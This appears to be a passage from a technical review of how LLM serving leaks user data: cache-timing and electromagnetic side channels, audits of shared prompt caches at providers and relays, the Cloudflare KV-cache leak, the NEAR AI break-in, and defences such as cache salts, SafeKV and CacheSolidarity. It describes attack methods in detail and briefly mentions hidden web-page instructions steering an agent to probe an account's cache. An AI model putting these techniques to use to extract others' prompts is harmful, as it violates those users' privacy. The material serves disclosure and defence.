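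The observer's program doesn't need administrator rights, but it must run on the same physical core as the conversion software. It must also send its own prompts to the model beforehand to learn the pattern of lookups. This pattern changes when the model's program restarts. A personal computer can meet these conditions, because an untrusted application may run beside a local model for days. Earlier cache attacks on local models needed less common conditions, such as access to the model's data in shared memory.

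Turning off the feature that lets two programs share a core would block the attack, but Weiss and colleagues cite a performance loss of 25% to 35%. Restarting the model's program or rearranging the table would force the observer to learn the pattern again.

### Electromagnetic emissions

A computer emits faint electromagnetic signals as it calculates, even if it runs no untrusted software and has no network connection. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) recorded these signals from a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, while it ran a Llama model with one billion parameters. They placed a probe under the board, directly beneath the processor. The most useful signal came from the last step for each token, when the model uses its final hidden state to score every possible next token.

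The researchers first identified, with 97.2% accuracy, which of 50 health and privacy keywords the model was generating in its answer. A second method estimated the model's hidden state and used it to choose from the whole vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. It was right 94.3% of the time for words it had learned from earlier recordings. For new words, it never ranked the right token first, but placed it among the top 100 in 67% of cases.

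They then tried to recover the prompt, since a hidden state also reflects the text that came before it. Over 1,024 prompts, the reconstruction contained the right keyword 88.7% of the time, and its average similarity in meaning to the original was 0.82. Failed reconstructions often contained a fragment of the keyword, such as "influen" for "influenza", or a related word.

But every prompt followed one short template, which asked the model to say only "hello" and the keyword. The text-recovery software had been trained on many other kinds of prompt, but not on this template. Since only the keyword changed, a reconstruction could get it wrong and still resemble the original. The keyword was also the word the model was about to generate when the probe recorded the signal. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a word the model is repeating, but it is much weaker evidence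 that an observer can recover private details that appear only in the prompt.

The researchers also fixed the processor's speed and used an electronic trigger to mark the start of the relevant calculation. They think an attacker could find the start without the trigger by matching patterns in the recording, and could handle changes in speed with more specialised equipment. They expect graphics processors to be harder to read, because these run faster and do many calculations at once.

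## What have audits of commercial services found?

Testing a commercial cache requires only an account, whereas recording traffic or electromagnetic emissions requires a position near the user or the machine. Researchers cannot inspect providers' caches directly, so they have sent text to live services from one of their own accounts and checked whether it was already cached for another. In 2024 they found several services that shared a cache among all customers. Later tests mostly found separate caches for customers who dealt with a provider directly, but shared caches for some who went through an intermediary.

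### Comparing two sets of response times

For *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 services in September and October 2024. A single fast response is weak evidence of caching, because network delays and server load vary. They therefore compared a set of response times for prompts whose opening text had recently been sent to the same service with a set for prompts with new text.

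The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to reject, is that the service doesn't cache prompts. Both sets of times should then follow the same distribution. The test measures the largest gap between them:

D = max |F₁(t) − F₂(t)|

Here F₁(t) is the share of repeated texts that get a response within t seconds, F₂(t) is the share for new texts, and the maximum is over all values of t. If 70% of repeated texts but only 30% of new ones get a response within half a second, D is at least 0.4. An observer who called every response within half a second "cached" would have an advantage of 0.4, so D also indicates how much a simple timing rule could reveal.

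Chance alone always produces some gap. If the service doesn't cache prompts and each set contains n times, the probability of a gap of D or more is roughly

2 × e^(−n × D²)

With 250 timings per set, a gap of 0.4 would arise by chance about once in 10¹⁷ tests. Gu and colleagues reported caching only when the probability of the observed gap arising by chance was below one in 100 million. At that threshold, the chance of any false alarm in 100 tests is at most one in a million.

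The strict limit makes the positive results very reliable, but the test can miss weaker leaks. With 250 timings per set, D has to reach about 0.28, so the test would usually miss a leak that gave an observer an advantage of 0.2.

Gu and colleagues detected a cache shared among all users at seven of the 17 services, including OpenAI. They reported their results to the providers before publication, and at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or documenting their caches. Fahey (2026) writes in *CacheProbe* that most providers have since separated caches by account or organisation. Gu and colleagues also tried to extract unknown prompts but failed, so their evidence concerns only whether a known text was in a cache.

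The audit also showed that caching can leak information about a provider's own technology. Gu and colleagues found timing evidence that OpenAI's server reused work when texts sent to its embedding model shared an opening. This implied that the model was decoder-only, like most chat models, which OpenAI had not made public. In embedding models that aren't decoder-only, the numbers computed for each word depend on the whole text, including the words after it, so a server can't reuse any of that work if the ending changes.

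### Documented cache boundaries

Several providers now state in their documentation who can share a cache. Sun, Cai and colleagues collected the following boundaries in August 2026 for *KeyPooling*.

| Service | Requests can share a cache within | How caching starts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One organisation | Automatically, if the prompt is long enough |
| Anthropic, directly or through two partner platforms | One workspace | The customer asks for it in the request |
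| Anthropic's models on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | One organisation | The customer asks for it in the request |
| Google's Gemini, implicit cache | One project | Automatically |
| Google's Gemini, explicit cache | One project | The customer creates a cache and refers to it later |

An organisation is usually a company's whole account with the provider, and workspaces and projects are divisions within it. OpenAI's projects share a cache, so two departments with separate projects can still get cache hits on each other's text. Anthropic's workspaces have separate caches when the company uses Anthropic's own service, but not on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud.

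Fireworks and Groq, which host open models, documented separate caches for each organisation when Fahey tested them in late 2025. DeepSeek described a separate cache for each user in 2024, according to Gu and colleagues.

Others within the boundary can detect a text for as long as the provider keeps it cached. In October 2026, that was between about five minutes and 24 hours at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to documentation that Sun and Xiao consulted. Customers choose how long an explicit Gemini cache lasts, and Google charges them for the storage.

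Sun, Cai and colleagues also tested three unnamed providers directly. At one, two accounts with separate credentials never read each other's cached text in five trials. At another, they found no sharing between workspaces. At the third, two teams that used the same conversation identifier appeared to share cached text, since the service reported 832 more cached tokens than the background level of 128. The researchers didn't vary the identifier, so they couldn't tell whether it caused the sharing.

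### The vLLM advisory and cache salts

Organisations that run their own model with vLLM have to set these boundaries themselves. The vLLM project has published a security advisory on the timing side channel in its prefix cache, and recommends cache salts as a defence in its documentation. Pennas and colleagues cite this advisory and a separate one on hash collisions.

The operator decides whether each company, team or user gets its own salt. If the operator supplies none, all requests can match one another.

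A salt works only if every part of the system uses it. Sun and Xiao cite research on servers that keep the KV cache in a shared storage layer. If that layer omits the salt from its own labels, response times again reveal which texts it holds.

None of the commercial providers that Sun, Cai and colleagues measured offered customers a salt with a security guarantee. OpenAI lets customers attach a cache key to a request, but the key only influences which machine handles the request. Fahey points out that two users with different keys can still share a machine, because the number of machines is limited.

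### One account, many customers

A provider's cache boundary doesn't separate customers who share a relay or gateway account, because the provider treats them as one organisation. According to *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), people use relays for lower prices, convenient payment or access to models unavailable in their region.

Fahey tested this in November and December 2025 with OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models. Fahey compared three routes to the same providers: direct access, OpenRouter's default route, and OpenRouter with each customer's own provider key. Fahey looked for cache hits in response times and in the providers' reports of cached tokens. The table shows the results when one account sent text and a second account then sent text with the same opening.

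| Provider | Direct access | OpenRouter's default route | OpenRouter with customers' own keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | Cached tokens reported at a 100% hit rate | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Clear timing difference | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | Cached tokens reported for 4.8% of requests | No sharing detected |

The prompts were random, so another customer is very unlikely to have sent the same text. The comparison also rules out a provider-wide cache as the explanation, since that would have produced hits on the other two routes too.

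Fahey contacted OpenRouter on 14 November 2025 and sent it a draft of the paper in December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not respond after Fahey invited its team to look at it.

### Gateways that researchers configured

*KeyPooling* examined how a relay can fail to keep its customers separate. Sun, Cai and colleagues installed five open-source gateways, each with two customers sharing one provider credential, the key that identifies an account to the provider. They connected each gateway to OpenAI and then to Anthropic. In all ten combinations, the second customer's request read text from the cache that only the first customer had sent.

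The researchers chose the shared credential, so these results show what the software permits, not how often companies use it that way. But the arrangement was close to the default, since none of the five programs chose a credential based on which customer sent the request. Three of them chose again from the relay's credentials for every request, which could gradually spread one customer's text over the caches of every account the relay owned. Buying more accounts would then increase the number of caches where someone else might find that text.

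An operator can assign customers to separate credentials, but credentials help only if the provider gives each one its own cache. Two keys from the same OpenAI organisation don't qualify, and customers can't create additional organisations themselves. Anthropic allows at most 100 workspaces per organisation. If a relay spreads N customers evenly over D separate caches, the number of pairs of customers who share one is

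D × (N / D) × (N / D − 1) / 2

If 1,000 customers are split evenly among 100 workspaces, each with its own cache, 4,500 pairs of customers share a cache. That is 0.9% of all possible pairs, whereas with a single cache every pair would share. Each customer still shares a cache with nine others.

The same software can let customers share a cache for some models but not for others. In one version of a gateway called Sub2API, two customers who set the same identifier shared a cache on the general route to OpenAI-style services, which passed that identifier on. They didn't share a cache on the route for xAI's Grok models, which created a different identifier for each customer.

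### Relays in production

The researchers could not control how live relays assigned accounts, so their production results are better evidence of what customers encountered in mid-2026. They used their own accounts for both customers.

| Live service | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenRouter's own provider accounts, one route | Sharing in 5 of 5 trials |
| OpenRouter with customers' own keys, same route | Sharing in 0 of 5 trials |
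| OpenRouter, 28 popular closed models | Sharing on at least one route for 12 models, none detected for 1, inconclusive for 11, not tested for 4 |
| Two relays running the NewAPI gateway | Sharing at one; at the other, none in one direction and inconclusive in the reverse |
| Two relays running Sub2API | Sharing in 2 of 9 trials at one and 1 of 8 at the other |
| Two relays running unidentified software | Sharing in both directions at each |

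The 12 OpenRouter models with sharing accounted for 33.7% of the tokens processed by the 28 models and 7.1% of all tokens on the platform. These shares of usage don't show how many requests were exposed, because OpenRouter could send requests for the same model along several routes and the researchers used only one pair of accounts.

The other relays were also a small and uneven sample. The researchers found suitable services for only two of the five gateway programs. The results show that independent operators had the same problem, but the sample can't establish how common it was.

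### Resellers behind resellers

A relay may buy access from another relay. In one experiment by Sun, Cai and colleagues, the outer relay kept customers separate, but the inner one replaced their identifiers with a single value, so the customers shared a cache again. The customer deals only with the outer relay and may not know the inner one exists.

Caches can also expose these hidden connections. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao cite an August 2026 study by Ji, Wei and colleagues that introduced CacheTracer, a method for uncovering dependencies among resellers through prefix-cache side channels. If random text sent through one reseller turns up in the cache of another, both probably send requests through the same provider account, even if they suggest otherwise on their websites.

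Resellers have commercial reasons to pool accounts. Willison (2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard into resellers that pool credentials from free trials, unprotected support chatbots and, in some cases, stolen credit cards. Most of these resellers use One API or its more actively developed offshoot, NewAPI. Both are legitimate programs that spread requests over many credentials. NewAPI was one of the five gateways in *KeyPooling*.

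Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 open-source projects that turn free access to chat websites and other products into a separate programming interface. The projects contained 1,588 connections to AI services, and 19.1% of these could choose or rotate among several accounts. Hou and colleagues didn't test for shared caches, but the provider may not see each person who uses such a service as a separate customer, and one person's requests may go through different accounts.

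API gateways also disclose little to customers about their routing, caching and billing policies, according to *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026).

### What a negative result can show

When a second account sends the same random text as the first and its cached-token count includes that text, the two accounts shared a cache on that route at that moment. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the service may keep the accounts' caches separate, the second request may have gone to a different machine, or the server may already have discarded the text.

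As a check, Sun, Cai and colleagues had the first customer resend the same text after the second customer's attempt. If the first customer also got no cache hit, they recorded the result as inconclusive. The 11 inconclusive OpenRouter models failed this or another kind of check.

Small audits can easily miss occasional sharing. Fahey found it in 4.8% of requests to OpenAI through OpenRouter's default route. If each attempt had an independent 4.8% chance of a hit, an audit of ten attempts would find none 61% of the time. Sun, Cai and colleagues found no hits in five trials with customers' own keys, and they calculate that this result is compatible with a true rate of up to 52%. Fahey's tests of direct access to OpenAI and Groq used 250 trials each, for which the same calculation gives a limit of about 1.5%. These tests are much stronger evidence of separation, but they covered only one model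 at each provider during the weeks of testing.

The choice of signal also matters, because a timing test can miss a cache that exists. OpenAI's usage figures showed that it cached text for repeated requests from the same account, but Fahey's timing test didn't detect this on any of the three routes.

A relay can also change usage figures before passing them on. *What the Middleman Delivers* compared 20 relays with the official services and found five that reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens for identical requests. It tested the relays' answers, tool permissions and billing in two rounds. Of 35 combinations of relay and model, seven gained or lost a warning between rounds. The study didn't test caches, but it shows that a relay's behaviour can change soon after an audit.

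Separate caches don't rule out leaks through a shared queue. Sun and Xiao tested for those leaks separately by measuring load visibility. An auditor would need records from the provider and every relay to establish which cache each request used.

Gu and colleagues, Fahey, and Sun, Cai and colleagues report no case of someone using cache timing to steal a real customer's prompt. In both relay studies, the researchers controlled both the "victim" and the observer and sent invented text. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because the victim would still receive a normal answer and the thief's requests could look like ordinary paid use.

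## How have serving faults handed one customer's data to another?

In at least two incidents, customers received other people's data directly because software mixed up memory or connections that many customers shared. The audits of shared caches, by contrast, relied on indirect evidence such as response times and token counts.

### The Cloudflare leak

Cloudflare's Workers AI service hosts open models for its customers. On 27 August 2026, Cloudflare added GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Over the next two weeks, 155 of the model's answers contained data from other customers' requests. Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026) quotes Cloudflare as saying that all 155 were answers to prompts of more than 681,280 tokens, and that the data came from requests sent to the same model shortly before.

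Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026), published on 26 October, attributes the exposure to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang. Cloudflare used separate groups of machines for prefill and decode. It allowed prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the prefill machines had room for the keys and values of only 681,280, so a permitted prompt could exceed the available memory by up to 367,296 tokens.

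Prefill and decode machines can have different amounts of space for the KV cache, even when they run the same model. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer*, a post from 3 August, describes how the company served the previous version, GLM-5.2. It compressed the model's weights to 4 bits on the decode machines but kept them at 8 bits on the prefill machines, where the 4-bit version was slower. The 8-bit weights took up about 88 gigabytes on each processor and the 4-bit weights about 52, so the prefill machines had less space left for the cache. If Cloudflare set up GLM-5.3 the same way, this could explain the smaller limit.

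Cloudflare knew about the mismatch before the launch. *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the company expected SGLang to reject any prompt that didn't fit and to return an error.

### A rejected request that kept running

SGLang marked these prompts as rejected and internally replaced each one with a single-token placeholder. A later check tested only whether prefill had finished with the request, not whether SGLang had rejected it, so the request continued to the decode machine.

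Servers divide the memory for the KV cache into pages, each with room for a fixed number of tokens. The decode machine had reserved enough pages for the customer's prompt, but the prefill machine filled only one, for the placeholder, and the decode machine then read all the reserved pages. Inference programs usually don't clear pages between requests, because overwriting them later is faster, so the unfilled pages still held keys and values from earlier customers' requests.

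Suppose a customer sends a prompt of 700,000 tokens and each page holds 64 tokens (an invented figure). The decode machine reserves 10,938 pages, but the prefill machine writes to only one. The other 10,937 still contain whatever earlier requests left there. The model cannot distinguish these pages from the current prompt's, so it continues the text as if they belonged to it. The customer receives a fluent answer with the normal HTTP success code.

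Cloudflare's tests before the launch missed the problem because they checked status codes and whether answers were delivered, but not the answers' content. An answer containing another customer's data would therefore pass. A test that hid a distinctive sentence in a very long prompt and asked the model to repeat it would probably have caught the problem, because the placeholder had replaced the prompt.

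Another SGLang user had already reported the same bug on the project's public issue list on 6 July, but as a fault that made the model produce nonsense. That description was reasonable, because mixing pages from unrelated requests can produce nonsense as well as readable text. Language models also invent names and details, so even someone who received a real customer's data could have mistaken it for an ordinary model error.

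### Why the recipients didn't have to guess

A faulty server can reveal a few sentences of another customer's text in a single answer. Song and colleagues needed thousands of requests to recover that much by timing a shared cache, which only lets an observer confirm guesses.

The model can turn leftover keys and values back into words, as it did with the stolen caches in Luo and colleagues' experiments. At Cloudflare, the server itself loaded the leftover pages into the model that had produced them, so keeping a model's weights secret does not protect against this kind of fault.

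Text reconstructed by this method can be inexact, as Luo and colleagues' was even with complete caches from one conversation. Fragments from several requests would probably give less accurate results. But even a loose paraphrase can reveal a diagnosis or the terms of a contract.

Giving each customer a separate cache salt wouldn't have prevented the leak. A salt only affects the lookup of reusable text, and the decode machine didn't look anything up. It read the pages it had reserved for the request, which came from memory that all customers shared.

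A fault of this kind is harder to use against a specific customer than a timing attack, because the recipient can't choose whose data appears or what it concerns, and can't easily tell which parts are real. But a fault can expose text that nobody was looking for.

### Discovery and disclosure

Gadi Evron, a researcher at the security company Knostic, reported the leak late on 8 September through Cloudflare's bug bounty programme. The next day, Cloudflare declared an incident and reproduced the leak within 25 minutes. It withdrew the model from public use at 14:00 UTC and restored it at 19:40 with a corrected configuration and a patched version of SGLang.

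The new memory pool on the prefill machines holds about 2.04 million tokens, three times as many as before and almost twice the longest permitted prompt. The patched software rejects overlong prompts before any data moves between machines. Cloudflare also now compares the size of the pool with the longest permitted prompt before each deployment.

Customers learned little at the time. IsDown's *Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors* (2026), a copy of the public status notice of 9 September, describes a minor incident of increased errors that lasted about six hours. Digital Matters found no mention of data exposure in the original notice. Cloudflare published its full account almost seven weeks later, on the same day that the SGLang team published *SGLang security update*.

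The delay gave the developers time to release a fix for the program's other users. Version 0.5.22, which Cloudflare recommends, came out on 19 October. But during those weeks, customers whose text had leaked had no public warning that they might need to change a password or inform their own clients. Neither Digital Matters nor Cornelißen found any statement in Cloudflare's report that the company had contacted these customers.

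Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had deliberately exploited the bug, and said the affected requests looked like normal use with long prompts. The figure of 155 is the number of answers, not the number of people whose data leaked. One answer could draw on pages from several customers, and the leaked data belonged to people other than the recipient.

### Writes that arrive too late

The SGLang team's post also describes a wider class of faults, which it calls "distributed use-after-free". In an ordinary use-after-free, a program gives up a piece of memory but continues to use it after the system has assigned it to something else. In the distributed version, one machine gives up the memory and another continues to write to it.

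This can happen because the two machines work in parallel. According to NVIDIA's documentation for its serving software, Dynamo, the decode machine usually starts by reserving memory for the keys and values and sending the prefill machine the memory's location. The prefill machine then processes the prompt and writes the results directly into that memory over the network, while the decode machine periodically checks whether they have arrived.

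According to SGLang's documentation, by default the decode machine reserves the memory before prefill has finished, and the prefill machine can send the first parts of a long prompt's cache while it works on the rest. A customer may cancel the request partway through. The following example, with invented times, shows what can then go wrong.

| Time | Prefill machine | Decode machine |
|---|---|---|
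| 0 seconds | Starts processing Anna's prompt | Reserves pages 1 to 100 for Anna |
| 2 seconds | Starts writing Anna's data to those pages | Waits for the data |
| 3 seconds | Continues writing | Releases the pages because Anna has cancelled |
| 3.1 seconds | Continues writing | Gives pages 1 to 50 to Ben, whose data arrives from a second prefill machine |
| 3.2 seconds | Finishes its last writes for Anna | Starts Ben's answer with some of Anna's data in Ben's pages |

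Ben has sent a prompt of ordinary length, so a limit on prompt size wouldn't prevent this. The fault depends on a cancellation at the wrong moment, so it is harder to reproduce than the Cloudflare leak and easier for tests to miss.

The risk also depends on which machine initiates the transfer. According to llm-d, an open-source project that runs models across many machines, the prefill machine pushes the data to the decode machine in SGLang, while the decode machine pulls it in vLLM. A machine that pulls data controls when its own memory changes, so it is less exposed to late writes. But in principle it could read pages that the prefill machine has already reused for another customer, unless the prefill machine keeps them until the transfer ends.

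According to Cornelißen's summary of the SGLang team's post, late writes could occur in standard configurations from early 2025, starting with the 0.4 series. They affected installations that ran prefill and decode on separate servers and used Mooncake, NIXL or MORI to transfer the cache between them. A single server that didn't transfer its cache this way was not affected. Version 0.5.21 protects installations with Mooncake or NIXL by default, and version 0.5.22 extends this to MORI. The team planned further corrections for version 0.5.23 and did not add the fixes to older series.

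### Capacity checks, checksums and page tags

The Cloudflare leak would not have happened if somebody had enforced a simple rule before the launch:

longest permitted prompt ≤ smallest KV cache pool that must hold it

SGLang prints the size of the pool at startup, so an operator can compare the two numbers in a minute. Cornelißen advises repeating the comparison after any change to the weights, their precision or the number of processors that share the model, because each of these affects how much memory is free.

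A program can also enforce such rules itself. LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (4 December 2026) says that earlier versions adjusted or ignored some settings they couldn't honour and continued with a warning. In the cases the new release covers, the server refuses to start or rejects the request with an error. The project now treats any silent override of an explicit setting as a bug. These errors inconvenience operators but are much easier to notice than a plausible answer computed from the wrong data.

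A capacity check can't detect a late write, so SGLang offers an optional checksum for that. A checksum is a short number calculated from a block of data, and it almost certainly changes if the data does. The decode machine compares the checksum of the cache it received with that of the cache the prefill machine sent. The option is off by default because it takes extra work, and it doesn't yet support every model design.

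Cloudflare had described another safeguard three weeks before GLM-5.3 went live. Each page of memory has a tag that changes whenever the server assigns the page to a new request, and the server records which pages and tags each request should use. Before supported decode operations, the server compares the pages' current tags with the recorded ones and stops the request if they differ. In Cloudflare's tests on a mid-sized model, the check reduced tokens processed per second by 0.38% to 0.79% and lengthened the slowest responses by 0.42% to 0.80%. Cloudflare enabled it separately for each deployment.

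According to the post, such a check is worthwhile even for very rare errors, because hundreds of requests read and write the same physical memory, and at Cloudflare's volumes a mistake that happens once in a billion operations would appear regularly. A service with ten billion operations a day, for instance, would expect ten such mistakes daily.

These safeguards cover different mistakes. The table below follows from how each one works and is not based on tests against these faults.

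| Safeguard | A request reads pages that nobody has filled | A late write changes another request's page | A request reads a page that now belongs to somebody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity check | Prevents the Cloudflare case | No protection | No protection |
| Clearing pages before reuse | Removes the old data | No protection | No protection |
| Checksum after the transfer | Detects it if the checksum covers every page that decode will read | Detects it only if the write arrives before the comparison | Detects it only if the page changes before the comparison |
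| Page tags | May miss it, because the pages do belong to the request | May miss it, because the tag stays the same | Detects it |

The most direct remedy for late writes is to keep a cancelled request's pages out of use until the prefill machine confirms that it has stopped writing. SGLang also has an option to reserve memory on the decode machine only after prefill finishes. The developers offer it to make memory use more efficient, but it also means that a request cancelled during prefill has no pages for late data to reach. Cancelling a request during the transfer could still lead to late writes.

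### The ChatGPT bug of 2023

Cancelled requests also caused the best-known earlier incident. On 20 March 2023, a change to OpenAI's servers led to a sudden rise in cancelled requests to Redis, a program that keeps frequently used data in fast memory. According to the security company cside, these cancellations triggered a bug in redis-py, the library OpenAI's software used to communicate with Redis. For part of that day, some ChatGPT users could see the titles of other active users' conversations.

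The underlying problem can occur on a single connection that returns replies in the order of the requests. Suppose a server asks for Anna's conversation titles, then cancels the request before collecting the reply. The reply remains in the connection. If the server reuses the connection for Ben, it collects Anna's titles and shows them to him. Every later reply may also go to the wrong person until the server closes the connection.

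The language model played no part in this bug, which could have occurred on any website that stores its users' data in this way. Redis held the titles as readable text, so they appeared unchanged, whereas a leftover KV cache has to pass through the model before anyone can read it.

Leftover data is an equally general problem. Cloudflare (2026) disclosed in September that its Containers product, which runs customers' programs, could expose data that earlier customers' programs had left on a disk. The LeftoverLocals vulnerability of 2024 involved the same mistake in graphics processors' memory. Operating systems have long cleared memory before giving it to another program, but an inference server manages the KV cache itself, inside one program, so this protection doesn't apply between its customers.

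### The break-in at NEAR AI

An intruder who breaks into a server can obtain prompts even if the server never mixes them up. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a break-in at a company that sells private access to AI models. The intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang that let outsiders run their own code on a server, and from there reached other parts of the company's systems. This was a different and more serious kind of flaw than the one behind the Cloudflare leak.

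On 8 November, the intruder could have observed any request the server was processing, including those in NEAR AI's confidential mode. NEAR AI doesn't say that the intruder read or copied any. The confidential mode uses confidential computing, but the intruder's code ran inside the protected environment, alongside SGLang and the customers' readable prompts.

NEAR AI publishes the code and settings of its confidential service so that customers can verify that the operator has installed the promised program. This check does not show whether the program has flaws. The company says it now analyses the inference software and the services around the protected environment as rigorously as the environment itself.

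A flaw in a widely used program can also affect many companies at once. SGLang runs on hundreds of thousands of graphics processors, according to LMSYS. NEAR AI reported the flaw to the SGLang project and installed a fix on all its own servers.

### Accounts, histories and logs

Most of the data NEAR AI confirmed stolen came from ordinary storage, not from the memory of a running model. The intruder downloaded account details, including names and email addresses, for about 100 users of a discontinued chat product. They also obtained the chat history, settings and logs of 18 AI agents on an older system that didn't use confidential computing. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had opened stored conversations or uploaded files from the chat product.

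Developers keep logs to find faults and monitor a service, but these records can contain more than intended. Logs exposed the keys that two customers used to access NEAR AI's service. Anyone with one of these keys could send requests as that customer until NEAR AI cancelled it.

NEAR AI published its report the day after the intruder had access to live requests, and described its findings as those of the investigation "to date". By then it had notified the users whose accounts or agents it knew the intruder had reached. Notifying them was easier than it would have been after the Cloudflare leak, because account records and agent histories identify their owners.

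Stored text is also exposed for longer than cached keys and values, which stay in a busy server's memory only until another request overwrites them. A fault like Cloudflare's therefore mainly reveals recent requests. A chat history or log remains readable until somebody deletes it, so an intruder who reaches it can copy months of conversations without understanding caches, batches or the model.

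## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Engineers could repair the faults at Cloudflare and NEAR AI once they knew about them. Timing leaks from a shared cache are harder to remove, because the cache is working as intended. An operator can give customers separate caches, share only text that seems safe, or share everything and hide the time saved. Separate caches give the simplest guarantee, so researchers usually compare the other approaches with them.

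### Separate caches

If two customers have different cache salts or partitions, neither can get a cache hit on the other's text, so one customer's cached text never shortens the other's response times. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao conclude that giving each account its own salt prevents other accounts from learning anything about its cached text, provided that the customer's answer lengths and later requests don't reveal it.

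The operator has to decide who may share a cache. Suppose that, of every 100 prompt tokens, 60 repeat text from the same conversation, 15 repeat the user's other conversations, 10 repeat text from colleagues on the same account, 5 repeat text from other companies and 10 are new. With these invented numbers, each sharing boundary would cause the following loss.

| Who can share a cache | Tokens reused | Tokens computed | Prefill work compared with full sharing |
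|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 90 | 10 | 1 |
| One company | 85 | 15 | 1.5 times |
| One user | 75 | 25 | 2.5 times |
| One conversation | 60 | 40 | 4 times |
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 10 times |

Separating companies' caches reduces reuse by only 5 tokens but increases prefill work by half, because the server previously had so few tokens to compute. Sharing each cache among fewer users also makes the server store more copies of the same text, which leaves less memory for other prompts.

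Real servers lose less than this, since limited memory and routing prevent some reuse even when everyone shares a cache. For *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao measured prefill throughput on two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model. Separating accounts kept 94.5% of full sharing's throughput when customers mostly repeated their own text, and 80.2% when more of the repeated text came from documents that several accounts used.

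They also estimated the effect on a service with 4,096 copies, where about 76% of prompt tokens had appeared in earlier requests. Full sharing gave slightly more than twice the throughput of no reuse, so giving every request its own salt would roughly halve the service's capacity.

Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, measured how much giving each user a separate cache delays responses. The time to first token increased by 2% to 9% for a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8% to 39% for a 70-billion-parameter one. In a test with longer conversations, it increased by 50% for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 118% for the larger DeepSeek-R1.

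The results vary so much partly because the workloads differ. In one collection of chats, Chu and colleagues found reuse rates of 7% within users and 25% between users. In another, the rates were 31% within users and 9% between them. In a collection of task prompts, users never repeated their own text, but the rate between users was 63%. Public collections like these may not resemble a provider's traffic. If cache hits between customers are as rare as in the work Nixon and colleagues cite, separating accounts reduces performance very little.

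### Boundaries inside an account

Isolating accounts from one another is enough only if the people who share an account trust each other. Sun and Xiao argue that sharing an API key shouldn't require that much trust, because someone allowed to send requests with a key shouldn't be able to learn what others have sent with it.

Software agents make the problem worse because they send requests that nobody has reviewed. A web page might contain hidden instructions that cause an agent to test what else is in the account's cache. Someone with a stolen key or another customer of the same reseller could also test the cache.

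The provider sees only accounts, so it can't separate the users within an account by itself. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao recommend that software that can tell users apart, such as a relay or a company's chatbot, send an isolation key with each request. The server would then use the key as a salt.

Application developers can get a similar effect without the provider's help. NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* advises them to put a unique session identifier near the start of the prompt. Text after the identifier can then match only requests from the same session. The method works only if other users cannot guess or copy the identifier. It also prevents sessions from sharing cached copies of any long instructions that come after the identifier.

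### SafeKV: sharing text that a detector approves

Chu and colleagues designed SafeKV to recover some of the reuse that is lost when users have separate caches. It marks every new cache block as private, so only the user who created it can reuse it. Software then checks the text in the background, so the user never has to wait, and makes the block available to everyone if it finds nothing sensitive.

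The check has up to three stages. Simple rules detect patterns such as telephone numbers, and then a small language model checks for private details that have no fixed format. If the small model's result is uncertain, the service's own large model checks the text and the recent conversation. Fewer than 8% of requests reached this last stage.

In the test with longer conversations, SafeKV reduced the extra delay from 50% to 12% for the Qwen model and from 118% to 34% for DeepSeek-R1. Its throughput was 1.36 to 2.66 times that of separate caches for each user.

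These savings depend on a detector that can make mistakes. The small model classified about 97% of ordinary test prompts correctly, but only about half of those whose private meaning depended on a longer context. DeepSeek-R1 classified more than 90% of the difficult prompts correctly. But it receives only the cases that the small model classifies with low confidence, so it cannot correct the small model's confident mistakes.

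Pennas and colleagues found that their own version of SafeKV missed private information in about 3% of prompts. It missed sentences such as "I pick up insulin weekly", which suggest a medical condition without naming one, and email addresses with the punctuation written out as words.

SafeKV has a second safeguard that makes a shared block private again if its pattern of use looks suspicious. In one test, this left an attacker able to tell cache hits from misses no better than by guessing. But the safeguard has to observe suspicious requests before it can act, so it can't stop an attacker who needs only one request.

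### CacheSolidarity: sharing until a second user arrives

CacheSolidarity, a system by Pennas and colleagues, records who created each cache block and restricts reuse after a second user has shared part of a prompt. It doesn't examine the meaning of the text.

Suppose Anna fills in a long standard form that ends with her client's name. Ben then sends the same form with a different name. His request reuses the form, and the server flags the point where the two prompts start to differ. If Carl later guesses the name of Anna's client, his request can reuse the form but not the blocks after the flag, which belong to Anna, so his correct guess takes as long as a wrong one.

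If Carl had been the first to reuse Anna's form, a correct guess would have given him a full hit, but a wrong one would have created the flag and blocked his later attempts. CacheSolidarity therefore usually limits an attacker to one useful guess.

Pennas and colleagues prove that an attacker can't distinguish the contents of other users' cache blocks except in two situations. One is a hit on the first block of a prompt, which has no earlier block for the server to flag. The other is the first time another user reuses a block, as in Carl's lucky guess. In four collections of prompts, up to 1.35% of prompts had private information in the first block. A language model guessed the private information on the first attempt in 1.5% to 5% of cases.

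The system achieved up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than separate caches for each user, and on average it performed within 5% to 10% of full sharing. It was also faster than the researchers' version of SafeKV in most tests, but those tests ran SafeKV's detector on the same processor as the main model, which put SafeKV at a disadvantage. The gap in speed was much smaller with a 70-billion-parameter model and a separate processor for the detector.

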